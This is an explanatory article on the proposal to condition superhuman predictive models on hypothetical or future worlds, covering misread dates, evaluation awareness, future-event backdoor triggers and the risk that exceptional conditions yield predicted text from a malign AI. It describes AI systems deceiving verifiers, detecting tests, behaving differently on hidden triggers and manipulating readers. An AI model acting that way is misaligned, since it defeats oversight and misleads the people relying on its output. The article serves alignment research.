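# Risks of conditioning a superhuman predictive model on hypothetical or future worlds

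## What conditioning a predictor means and why it was proposed

Conditioning a predictive model is a way to get useful intellectual work out of a very capable AI system without first giving it a goal to pursue. A predictive model, or predictor, is trained to assign probabilities to data it has not yet seen. Language models, for example, assign probabilities to the next piece of a text. Conditioning a predictor means fixing some observations, usually by writing them into its prompt, and asking what would most likely accompany or follow them. Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, want to use a future and much stronger predictor this way. They would describe to it a world in which careful people have solved a hard problem, then read its prediction of what those people would have written.

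Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues give the fullest statement of the proposal in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They call it the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models, and they spend much of their analysis on ways it could go fatally wrong.

### Prediction and log loss

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the basic procedure for generating text. The model calculates how likely each token is to come next, adds one of the most likely to the text, and repeats.

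During training the text already exists, so the developers can compare the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Suppose the training data contain many texts with the words "They dug all morning and found", and that the next word is "nothing" in 70% of them, "gold" in 20% and "bones" in 10%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities gets a penalty of 0.36 when the next word is "nothing", 1.61 for "gold" and 2.30 for "bones", or 0.80 on average. A model that puts 98% on "nothing" and 1% on each of the others gets a penalty near zero 70% of the time and 4.61 otherwise, or 1.40 on average. No set of probabilities has a lower average penalty than the true frequencies, so training pushes a model to be exactly as unsure as the data warrant.

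Losses on successive tokens add up. A model that gives one token a probability of 0.5 and the next token 0.2 has a total loss of 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30, the same as if it had given the two-token string a probability of 0.1. A next-token predictor therefore implicitly assigns a probability to every possible text.

### Conditioning as inference backwards

If a model assigns a probability to every text, the probability of a continuation given a prompt is the probability of the prompt and continuation together, divided by the probability of the prompt alone. Those probabilities are hard to get right for a prompt that nobody has written before. To do so, a model needs some representation of the world the text comes from.

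Hubinger and colleagues picture a set of hidden states, each corresponding to some aspect of the world, and treat the prompt as evidence about them. The predictor infers which states would have made the prompt likely, then predicts what those states would produce next. Evidence about the future can also inform inferences about the past. If we learn that somebody will dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that the treasure was already there yesterday, even though the digging did not put it there.

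Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a chest lies under a certain field. If it does, a newspaper will report a find tomorrow with probability one half. If it does not, the newspaper will print a false report of a find with probability one in a million. Given the report, the odds that the chest is there are 0.00005 to 0.000001, or about 50 to 1, so a good predictor would put the chance at 98% and continue the article accordingly. This estimate depends heavily on how often newspapers print false stories. If the probability of a false report were 1 in 10,000, the chance of a chest given the same report would be only about one in three.

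The background information in the model matters as much as the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on an observation that their lead author, Evan Hubinger, is moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little data about him might attribute the move to a wish to go home to his family. He grew up in the Bay Area, so a model with plenty of data about him might put more weight on an earthquake, because even a very good predictor would not have predicted one. Whoever writes a condition has to guess which explanation the model will assign the highest probability, and it may not be the one the writer had in mind.

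The hidden states are a way of reasoning about predictors and may not describe how one works internally. The picture goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used it as a simple test case. They expected any real model to reason in a messier way, with shortcuts and correlations mixed in. Hubinger and colleagues list other accounts of what a trained language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, but they reject the idea that a capable model only imitates one author at a time. What people write depends on what is happening around them, so a model that predicts their text well has to represent their surroundings too, probably in fine detail close to the author and only roughly further away.

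Methods other than prompting can also condition a model. Hubinger and colleagues count any method that produces a conditioned version of the original model's distribution as conditioning, and they think some kinds of fine-tuning qualify. Fine-tuning is further training that turns a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into something else, such as an assistant.

### Cameras and observation conditionals

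A report that Christiano and colleagues wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opens with an example in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system tries out sequences of actions on a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each one, and then carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to human judges. Some sequences would tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake, and the forecast footage would still look good. The predictor must represent the tampering internally to forecast that footage correctly, but it outputs only the footage. Christiano and colleagues asked how to get a model to output what it represents internally but does not show. Hubinger and colleagues asked what people could safely do with a predictor while that problem remains unsolved.

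Hubinger and colleagues apply the idea of a camera to language models. A language model's camera is the whole process that turns the world into training data: what people put on the internet, what the developers' software collects, what filters remove and how the rest is converted into tokens. The model learns to predict the output of this process, so it can't be conditioned on, or predict, anything that could never pass through it. For the sake of argument, Hubinger and colleagues assume very extensive cameras, including one pointed at an alignment researcher's desk, because developers who could build such a camera could also add its output to the training data.

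It follows that a user can only impose an observation conditional, which is a condition on what someone would see or write, not on what is true. A user can condition on "the camera shows a diamond" but not on "there is a diamond". Similarly, a user can condition on a page whose author claims to have solved alignment, but not on alignment having been solved. The page might exist because somebody solved the problem, because its author was mistaken or joking, or because a malign AI, one whose aims conflict with its readers' interests, wrote it to manipulate them. A user can add further observations, such as favourable expert reviews, to shift the odds among these explanations, but each is also text on a page with its own false-story rate, like the newspaper in Toronto.

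### The proposal and where it came from

Through the 2010s, writers on AI safety debated the merits of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, compared with an AI that acts in the world on its own. The debate later extended to language models. In mid-2022 Evan Hubinger posted a short puzzle about a language model that is a good model of the world whatever one conditions it on. A prompt makes the model simulate a helpful-looking agent named Alice, and the puzzle was whether other conditions could reveal whether Alice is deceptive. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, answered the puzzle and asked what else such a model could do for alignment research. Jose (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, discussed the same strategy that July and credited it to Janus, a pseudonymous writer whose "simulator theory" treats a language model as able to simulate many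 characters without being any of them. Hubinger, Jermyn and three co-authors then wrote the long analysis of January 2023.

Hubinger and colleagues propose having the model predict the most useful things that humans would write. They consider it highly unsafe to ask a predictor for an AI's output, since the predicted AI may itself be unsafe. This includes ordinary dialogues in which the model supplies the AI's lines. Their recurring example is asking the model to predict the results of people doing AI safety research, which they chose because it has the difficulties that any comparably hard task would have.

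The researchers whose work the model predicts may live in a counterfactual present, where conditions for research are better than they are now, or in the future. A user might ask for the contents of the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, in 2050. To predict them well, the model has to work out a plausible course of events between now and then and return what researchers would most likely have written. On a smaller scale, a user can condition on a researcher starting a project and ask for an observation of the outcome one year later, so the model has to predict what happens during that year. In each case people can read the research without waiting for anyone to do it. Hubinger and colleagues do not take a position on whether the present or the future makes the better target.

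### A demonstration with GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version of this on text-davinci-003, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always produced its most probable next token. Their first prompt was only a title, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The continuation began with a statement that, unfortunately, no single solution exists, followed by general remarks about defining a system's goals. This was a sound prediction, because a document with that title written at the time would very probably have contained no solution.

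The second prompt had "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the title. Readers of alignment research would recognize the label, since ARC had presented its work on latent knowledge as its first technical report. This time the generated text was presented as a full solution, with a set of principles and strategies for designing AI systems to follow. Adding a few words about the document's source had changed the kind of document the model predicted.

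Adding ARC's name to the prompt changed what the article claimed, but the result shows little beyond that. The passage that Hubinger and colleagues print is an introduction and contains no solution. As they point out, they had elicited a prediction of an article that claims to solve alignment, and the output doesn't show whether it was the model's best attempt. The model was also fine-tuned, so the result is hard to read as evidence about pure predictors. ARC's name did not seem to work on davinci, an older OpenAI base model with no fine-tuning, which tended to repeat itself at temperature zero. Each printed sample was their first try, so they did not pick out flattering ones, but the comparison rests on a single pair of outputs. An earlier draft used a future date instead of ARC's name, and they removed that example after further tests convinced them that the date's effect was not clearly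 real.

### Why a predictor looked safer

Much of the older worry about advanced AI concerned systems that search for whatever action best achieves a goal, because that action may be terrible by our standards. Jose argued that a predictor ranks outcomes by likelihood, not by how well they satisfy a goal. Its answer stays as close to the ordinary world as the condition allows. For example, a goal-directed optimizer asked for a large number of paperclips may turn everything within reach into paperclips, whereas a predictor conditioned on somebody acquiring a large number of paperclips will return the likeliest story, in which a person buys them at a shop.

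Hubinger and colleagues add that a pure predictor, as they define it, makes each output the best prediction it can and does not shape early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Such a model would have no reason to seize computers to predict better, unless it was predicting an agent who would do so. They also expected it to be easier to train a model whose true objective is prediction than one whose true objective is something richer, because prediction is so simple. That expectation is open to dispute, and a model that scores well on prediction could still contain a goal-directed process of its own.

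Conditioning a predictor also appealed to people because language models learn mostly from text written by humans, who wanted human things. Hubinger and colleagues judge that articles written exclusively by humans, even by unusual humans, are likely to be fairly safe to sample from. This is arguably a stronger reason for trust than the predictor's indifference. An indifferent model will predict a swindler's writing as readily as a careful researcher's, so the safety of its output depends on who the predicted author is.

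There were also practical reasons to propose conditioning in 2023. Hubinger and colleagues noted that developers spent the vast majority of their training compute on plain prediction, and they guessed that fine-tuning mostly directed existing abilities toward a task. Conditioning would then have required little beyond what companies were already doing. This part of the case is now dated. In 2024, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong remarked that questions about a model trained only to predict human text had become academic, because developers were adding synthetic data and several further kinds of training.

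### Why it might exceed imitation

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, so a model that learns from human text is not necessarily limited to human ability. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes. A person can write such a line by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a model has to factor the product to predict the rest of the line, which nobody can do for large numbers. Similarly, a scientist writing a results section only has to report what happened, while a predictor has to anticipate it. People also make errors without effort, but predicting which error a particular person will make requires a detailed understanding of that person.

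Readers of the post disagreed about how much this proves. Several accepted that log loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human skill. One agreed with the conclusion but called the comparison between the two tasks invalid, because people can also always get better at "being a human". Another exchange was about the difference between a perfect score and an attainable one. A perfect predictor would factor large numbers, but we can't infer from this how close a real network will come. After these objections, the argument supports only the modest claim that human authorship of the data does not by itself cap the model's ability at the human level.

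In ordinary use, a predictor far more capable than any author in its data will still produce average work when the prompt suggests an average author. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can play a person well enough to reproduce his errors without being as error-prone herself. To get better work, the user has to supply a condition that an average author would be unlikely to meet.

Jermyn worked out how to write such conditions. His starting prompt introduces Alice as the world's best alignment researcher, which he notes fits at least three characters: a capable and helpful Alice, a deceptive one, and a "Confused Alice" who merely thinks highly of herself. Adding that Alice has proved 132 mathematical theorems, and including the proofs, makes the confused version less likely. But because the user has to supply the proofs, this prompt cannot describe anyone much better than the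 best living mathematicians. In his next prompt, Jermyn instead states that Alice has solved 47 open problems and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. The user can write this without knowing any of the solutions, but no longer sees the proofs, so an Alice who had deceived the researchers and corrupted the programs would also fit the description. Jermyn suggests opening the interview by asking her for some of the proofs and checking them independently.

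Jermyn's most ambitious prompt describes a civilization rather than individual researchers. In the year 2000, humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities, restricts powerful chips, and begins spending 2% of its economic output on the alignment problem. It keeps these policies for two thousand years. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook on how to build safe superhuman AI, and over the following century others verify its proofs by machine and by hand. The prompt ends just before the textbook's contents, so that the model will write them. No author in the training data has worked under such conditions, so imitating any one of them would not produce this book. Jermyn would generate several versions of the textbook from slightly different histories, compare them, and run their proofs through checkers built by people in our own world.

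He was open about his strong assumptions that the model remains accurate whatever anyone conditions it on and can cover very long spans of time. A commenter doubted that a real model would simulate any such history. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, and a language model might likewise produce the text directly. The proposal would still work if the text were right, but the model can write a correct solution only if it is able to find one, with or without simulating two thousand years of research. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a condition can draw out a capability only if the model already has it. Given the same prompt, a weaker model would produce something that reads like a textbook from the year 4000, and readers would have to check the proofs to discover the difference.

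## Whether the model predicts the world it is asked about

A user who prompts a predictive model with the header of an Alignment Forum page from 2050 wants a forecast of what alignment researchers will have written by then. But the date is only an observation, and the model has to infer how it got there. If the most likely explanation is that a blogger made up the page last year, a good predictor will continue the blogger's text.

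The training data give a model reason to treat a prompt dated 2050 as false. Developers collected the data before 2050, so every document in them with that date is a story, a forecast, a joke or a typing error. A model will expect a genuine page from 2050 only if it allows for data collected after training. Suppose that 20 in every million training documents are dated 2050. Suppose also that the model gives a 1% chance to the collection continuing into the 2050s, and that in that case one document in a hundred would be a genuine page from 2050. It should then expect 100 genuine pages per million against 20 false ones, and treat the prompt as genuine with a probability of 83%. If it gives the longer collection a chance of only 1 in 10,000, that probability falls to about 5%.

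Hubinger and colleagues thought a model could reasonably allow for text written after its training data, since that data comes from many different dates and developers might well train a finished model further on newer text. But their best guess in 2023 was that language models mostly predicted text from an altered present that fitted the prompt.

### Four misreadings

If the model treats the page as a present-day text dated 2050, it will write what a present-day author would write, and the user will get today's research instead of research from 2050. GPT-3.5 seemed to do this. Even when Hubinger and colleagues explicitly told it to write an authentic future text, it tended to use "today" to mean the real present.

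The model may also take its prompt for fiction or parody. A title like "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could belong to a serious book or an April Fools' post on LessWrong. The author of a joke or a novel only needs something that sounds like a solution to alignment, so a model predicting that author would write only that. Mistakes in the prompt can have the same effect. If a video in the prompt subtly violates the laws of physics, the model may take it for an animated film and continue it as one.

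If the condition is improbable enough, the most likely explanation may be that somebody wrote it as a prompt to get an answer out of a model. The internet contains many such prompts, so a predictor will have learned what they look like. It may then predict more of the prompt, such as further instructions or invented endorsements, instead of the requested textbook. Even a model that faithfully predicts what would appear on the internet can do this, because the same text might appear there in a database of prompts.

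A language model also reads its own earlier tokens as part of the text it is continuing. If it recognizes them as its own, it has to predict what it will write next, and any prediction is correct because the model then writes what it predicted. It could predict a proof or a recipe and be right either way. Log loss normally ties predictions to something outside the model, but not in this case, so nobody can say much in advance about what the model will write.

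Hubinger and colleagues count all of these as minor challenges because a model that extends prompts or predicts itself is useless for nearly everything, so companies would have to fix the problem for commercial reasons. They consider the inference that some other AI wrote the text a separate and far more dangerous problem.

### What models take to be the present

Hubinger and colleagues tested the first misreading on text-davinci-002, another model in the GPT-3.5 series. They showed it excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether each was authentic, changing only the date. The model often judged an article inauthentic when it was dated after 2022 and authentic when it was dated earlier, even if nothing else in the text pointed to a particular year. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of Democratic success in midterm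 elections in odd-numbered years, when there are no midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. Since it missed these errors, its judgments about dates probably weren't very careful either. Hubinger and colleagues concluded only that they weakly believed GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses verb tense to infer which year a model treats as the present, since a model that pairs a year with past-tense verbs treats that year as over. Across 13 models, the implied current year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. It was 2020 for GPT-NeoX-20B, whose data end in September 2020, but 2021 for RedPajama-7B, whose data end in June 2023. One plausible reason for the lag is that people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the data contain relatively little about the last months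 before the cutoff.

Models can also tell later events from earlier ones. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate past events from events after the model's training. The probes were about 90% accurate. The researchers then trained models to behave differently when they saw news headlines from after the models' training cutoff, which shows that a model can use the distinction as well as represent it. Some of this ability may come from familiarity, because a headline that a model has seen many times is easy to tell from one it has never seen, whatever the model represents about dates.

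The boundary of a model's knowledge is blurred. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on events from successive periods and looked for points where their accuracy dropped. Most models had one or two such points, and Mixtral-8x22B had three. Gemma 3-4B refused to answer 13% of questions about events past the boundary and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99%, a difference that reflects their training after pretraining.

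Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model than GPT-3.5, has since misread the real present in ways that closely match the 2023 list. Google released it in November 2025 with pretraining data that ran only through 2024. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes how the model accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the date, and accepted the date only once it could go online. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer who used the model as an editor reports that its visible reasoning classed his reporting on recent events as "a purely fictional scenario".

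Three months later, the blogger jefftk (2026) collected further examples in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*. When he asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini noted in its reasoning that the search results were from 2026 and added, "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." For other questions, it inferred that the results were simulated, that someone was testing it, or that the user wanted predictions presented as current news. The results were genuine news reports with correct dates, and a prompt from 2050 would be far harder to believe. Still, jefftk found that, despite doubting the 2026 setting, Gemini nearly always ended up answering reasonably within it.

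### Spotting a fake and making one

To keep the model from noticing that a condition is artificial, the user would have to write something the model can't distinguish from a real observation. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this will work, because some properties of the world are easier to check than to produce. For example, a user might want to describe a future in which somebody has published the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number. The user couldn't supply the real factors, which are very hard to find, and a capable model would immediately detect wrong ones.

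The user can leave out details that are hard to fake, and the predictor will then average over what they might be. But if every missing detail is hard to fake, the predictor may infer from the pattern of omissions that the prompt is fake. Hubinger and colleagues also consider training a second model to reject unconvincing conditions, which works only if the second model is at least as good at spotting fakes as the predictor. Similarly, the predictor won't notice that it is reading its own output if it is better at generating text than at recognizing text it generated, but Hubinger and colleagues expect recognition to be easier, with some exceptions.

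Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, supports their doubts. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts earlier findings that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognize alignment tests and often identify their purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0.7 is a modest signal.

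The cues models use to recognize tests also change as models grow. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that larger models rely less on how a prompt is laid out and more on what it is about. Its material included school mathematics problems and records of real conversations with chatbots. A user can easily correct the layout of a condition, but correcting a context that makes no sense for the present date is much harder. A condition from 2050 is a different kind of artificial input from a test, but a model that can recognize one probably has much of the ability needed to recognize the other.

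This need not ruin the proposal. Hubinger and colleagues put more hope in a model that knows it is reading a prompt and still predicts what its camera would most likely show if the condition were true. They think such a model is quite plausible, though they are unsure whether training would favour it. Gemini's answers are mild evidence that it is plausible, since Gemini often suspected that its situation was invented and still answered sensibly. But Gemini's further training had rewarded helpful answers, so we can learn little from its behaviour about a pure predictor, which has no reason to be helpful.

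### The future or an altered present

A user can avoid the problem of dates by asking about the present with one thing changed, such as a world in which a solution to alignment came out this morning. The argument for this is that the future may contain powerful AIs with aims that conflict with ours, and they are more likely to have written a page from 2050 than a page from today. But asking about the present limits what the user can ask for, because if nobody alive could plausibly do a task, the model will predict that nobody does it, even if the model itself could.

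A full solution to alignment appearing this morning is so improbable that a model conditioned on it would have to predict an unusual cause, which may be worse than the user had in mind, such as a hidden AI that has deceived everyone. Hubinger and colleagues note that the model may instead infer a world where alignment research started earlier and is further along, which could limit how strange its explanation gets. The size of this effect would depend on the probability the model assigns to such worlds.

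Developers could also filter out training data that makes the condition implausible. This works only if the model doesn't notice the gaps and learn to predict the filter. Telling a model to set aside what it knows appears to be a poor substitute. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a study of models told to pretend that they didn't know an outcome. Their forecasting error differed by 52% from that of models that really didn't know it.

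The people in an unusual hypothetical present might also notice that it is unusual. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a company that makes its decisions by having a model predict an interview with Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might notice that his answers are being used to run a company and conclude that he is in a simulation, and it isn't clear what he would say then. This is less likely if the conditions could plausibly occur in the real world.

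### Training and prompting remedies

Hubinger and colleagues thought it quite likely that developers could train a model to predict the future even if it didn't do so by default. One method is to show it the training data in chronological order, so that it has seen only the past when it predicts what came next. A question about tomorrow would then be the same kind of task it was trained on.

But most of those questions would reach only a tiny distance ahead. Unless the developers leave large gaps in the data, the model rarely has to predict more than moments past what it has just read, and with large gaps it gets very few examples. Hubinger and colleagues suggest chaining many short predictions together, but an early error would then carry into every later step. *TiMoE* (2025) shows that developers can keep periods apart by training a separate part of a language model on each slice of time,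 with no text from later periods. They can then add a part for a new period without retraining the others. Its tests measured whether the model answered questions with facts from the right period, which is much easier than forecasting the next one.

Date and source tags are a more direct remedy. Developers would mark every training document with its true date and web address, and a user could then condition on a tag that places a page on the Alignment Forum in 2050. In the earlier example, 20 in a million documents were presented as coming from 2050. If the developers' software writes the tags, far fewer documents will carry a false one, perhaps one in a hundred million. Even a model that assigns the longer collection only a 1 in 10,000 chance should then be 99% confident that the tagged page is genuine. Tags won't help if the model has learned that its camera stopped permanently on a certain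 day, because a labelling error is then the only possible explanation for a later date.

Hubinger and colleagues credit Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds with the refinement of inserting the tags at random points in each document. A user could then stop the model anywhere, prompt it with the marker that opens a tag, and read its probabilities for the date and source. This would reveal some of the misreadings before anyone relied on the output, such as when the model attributes a supposed forecast to a humour site in the current year.

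The scheme requires every tag in training to be genuine, and Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit to this as visibly as possible. Users could still write false tags into prompts, as long as the model has learned to predict only its training data and not every similar data stream. Researchers had already used timestamps in training on a small scale. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) surveys such work, including a model trained partly to work out when documents were written.

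The remaining remedy is to condition on corroborating observations, such as seeing the textbook on several days, none of them April 1, along with technical analyses, news reports and cryptographically signed endorsements from alignment researchers. Each addition makes it less likely that the textbook is a joke. However, signatures are easy to check and hard to forge, so the user would need real researchers to sign a statement about a book that doesn't exist. A long list of convenient endorsements also looks more like a prompt than a set of real observations.

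Hubinger and colleagues mention a way to avoid fabricating some evidence. For example, the user can condition on a second model having judged that a picture shows a dog, and leave the predictor to fill in the picture, rather than supply an artificial one.

### Stories about the future

In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) tested whether a different framing could get better forecasts from a model. Between April and June 2023, two research assistants asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questions about 2022. At the time, OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of the models' training data. The direct prompts asked for a prediction, while the "future narrative" prompts asked for a story in which the event had already happened, such as a family watching the 2022 Academy Awards as the presenter reads the nominees and announces the winner. Each assistant ran every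 prompt 50 times on each model, for a total of 100 answers per prompt from each model.

| Award | GPT-4 correct, direct prompt | GPT-4 correct, story prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of the gain from the stories came from avoiding refusals. When asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 declined to choose in almost half the trials and named several people in another 26%, but when it named one person, it was usually the winner, Will Smith. The Best Actress results are better evidence that the stories help, because even among direct answers that named one person, only about one in five was correct, compared with 42% of all the stories. The stories helped GPT-3.5 less reliably. They gave Best Supporting Actor to J. K. Simmons in 83 of 100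 trials and to the real winner, Troy Kotsur, in only two. Repeating a prompt 100 times measures how consistently a model gives an answer, so the table still covers only five events.

Pham and Cunningham checked whether the models had seen data from 2022 by asking for lottery numbers, the finalists of a college basketball tournament and the highest-grossing films of early 2022. Both models failed under both kinds of prompt, so a large leak is unlikely, but a small one is harder to rule out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend months past its stated cutoff, and that later feedback from users can add more. Even a small amount of later data could easily have included the news that Smith struck a presenter on stage the night he won.

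The economic results are more informative about conditioning. Both models refused when asked directly for inflation in 2022. A story in which an unnamed economist lectures to students contained mostly wrong figures. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, in every month the range of GPT-4's answers included the inflation the public expected, as measured by a University of Michigan survey. But the range was wide. For October 2021, only a month after the stated cutoff, 90% of the answers lay between 2.5% and 6.25%. Naming a better-informed speaker improved the output, much as ARC's name had changed the article about alignment.

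Pham and Cunningham then told GPT-4 about Russia's invasion of Ukraine before asking for Powell's speech. This information was true and relevant, so it should have improved a good predictor's answer, but GPT-4's inflation figures came out lower and less accurate. More corroborating detail doesn't reliably improve the predictions of a model that updates on it badly.

### How far ahead language models can forecast

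Even a model that reads the date correctly can describe 2050 only as well as it can forecast. By 2026, language models were very good at forecasting over weeks and months. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 0.101 for the best model on its benchmark, ForecastBench, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

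In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI. These systems search for current news and combine several models, so they are very different from a predictive model given only a prompt.

The claim of parity is contested. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. *Not So Fast* (2026), by Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' work, objects that the AI systems were compared with an outdated baseline. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction markets, for which each forecaster sees the market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction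 for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median didn't beat it either, so this result is as much evidence against the benchmark's ability to rank the best forecasters as it is against the AI systems.

Forecasting contests on questions that nobody can yet answer avoid the problem of leaks. Metaculus's professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in each of four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027. That September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that the cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and that its questions resolve within about four months. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long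 enough for anyone to test them rigorously over several years.

The evidence on longer-range predictions is indirect. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark on which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the models' training data aged. Access to recent news reduced the decline but did not eliminate it, and a model asked now to predict 2050 would not have news from the years just before it.

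Conditioning also depends on forecasting what would follow if something else happened, a skill these contests mostly don't test. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new benchmark. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, which would shape almost any account of 2050. When the blog's author asked whether a forecasting model could be told to assume that AI will advance very fast, the experts said this doesn't work because the model raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what else would follow.

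## Why an exceptional answer suggests an AI wrote it

A model that correctly reads the date on a page still has to work out who wrote the page. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990, the most likely explanation for an exceptionally strong game was that exceptional people had played it. By 2022, if the game was strong enough, an AI had almost certainly played it. The moves could be identical, but machines had become much better at chess than people, so exceptionally strong play had become evidence that the player was an AI.

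AI systems play chess better than people, and they could come to do better research too. Once they surpass people at some kind of work, a good predictor conditioned on outstanding work of that kind should predict an AI author. This does no harm in chess. But a user who conditions on an outstanding alignment textbook intends to act on its contents, and one possible author is a malign AI that wrote it to manipulate its readers. Hubinger and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as AI improves, because AIs will write more of the text in the training data and a very good result will be stronger evidence of an AI author.

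### The calculation

Suppose a user conditions on a page that presents a full solution to alignment, with endorsements from respected researchers. Let q be the baseline probability, which is the probability the predictor gives, before any condition, to a malign AI already being able to fake its observations. Let f be the chance that such an AI, if it exists, does fake this page. Let h be the chance that humans produce the page if there is no such AI. The page then comes from a malign AI with probability qf and from humans with probability (1 − q)h. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a malign AI wrote the page is:

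qf / (qf + (1 − q)h)

This is the same calculation as for the buried treasure in Toronto, with the AI's fakes in place of the newspaper's false reports. It leaves out the case where a malign AI exists but humans still write the page, which adds almost nothing when q is small.

The table shows the result for q = 0.001, which means the predictor initially assigns a 99.9% probability to there being no such AI. All the numbers are invented.

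| Chance that humans produce the page (h) | f = 1 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

If a malign AI would certainly fake the page and humans had one chance in a hundred of writing it, a human author is still much more likely. If humans had one chance in ten thousand, the predictor should be 91% confident that the AI wrote it. This can happen even if the page contains no sign of forgery, because humans were so unlikely to write it.

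The left-hand column follows *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (james.lucassen and evhub, 2022; evhub is Evan Hubinger), which assumes that the AI would meet any condition the user might impose, so f is 1. If a condition would come about naturally with probability x, imposing it then multiplies the odds of a malign AI by 1/x. By Hubinger and colleagues' rule, the user should expect to read a malign AI's output if the predictor gives the condition a lower probability than the baseline probability of a malign AI. If the AI is less than certain to match the observations, that threshold is multiplied by the probability that it does. In the table, the probability reaches 50% where h is about equal to q times f.

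These are the predictor's probabilities, and the user has to guess them. A user may think that humans have a 1% chance of solving alignment by a certain date, while the model, which may have better information about the problem, assigns 0.01%. With f = 1, the user would believe the risk was 9% when it was really 91%. The baseline probability, q, may also be much higher than one in a thousand. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor could be very uncertain about what other AI companies have already built, which alone might make q quite high by the time anyone has a predictor strong enough for the proposal.

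Asking about a later date further raises the probability that an AI wrote the page, because a malign AI that doesn't exist when the prediction starts may exist by the time the page is written. james.lucassen and evhub write that a model asked for a thousand years of history under weak conditions will probably describe a world that failed at alignment somewhere along the way, while ten years might be fine. If the predictor gives a 10% chance to a malign AI existing by 2050, a page that humans had a 1% chance of writing by then has a 92% chance of coming from the AI, compared with 9% when q was one in a thousand.

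Asking about the present removes this extra risk, but it also makes h smaller, so a hidden AI can still be the likeliest explanation.

### Why the AI need not exist

A predictor can attribute a page to a malign AI even if its training data contain nothing written by one, as long as it gives some probability to such AIs existing. Log loss gives an infinite penalty if an event that was assigned zero probability happens, so a good predictor will assign some probability to superintelligent AIs having contributed to its data or doing so later. Conditioning on something that humans are unlikely to produce then raises that probability. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that we should expect models to predict malign superintelligences before any exist.

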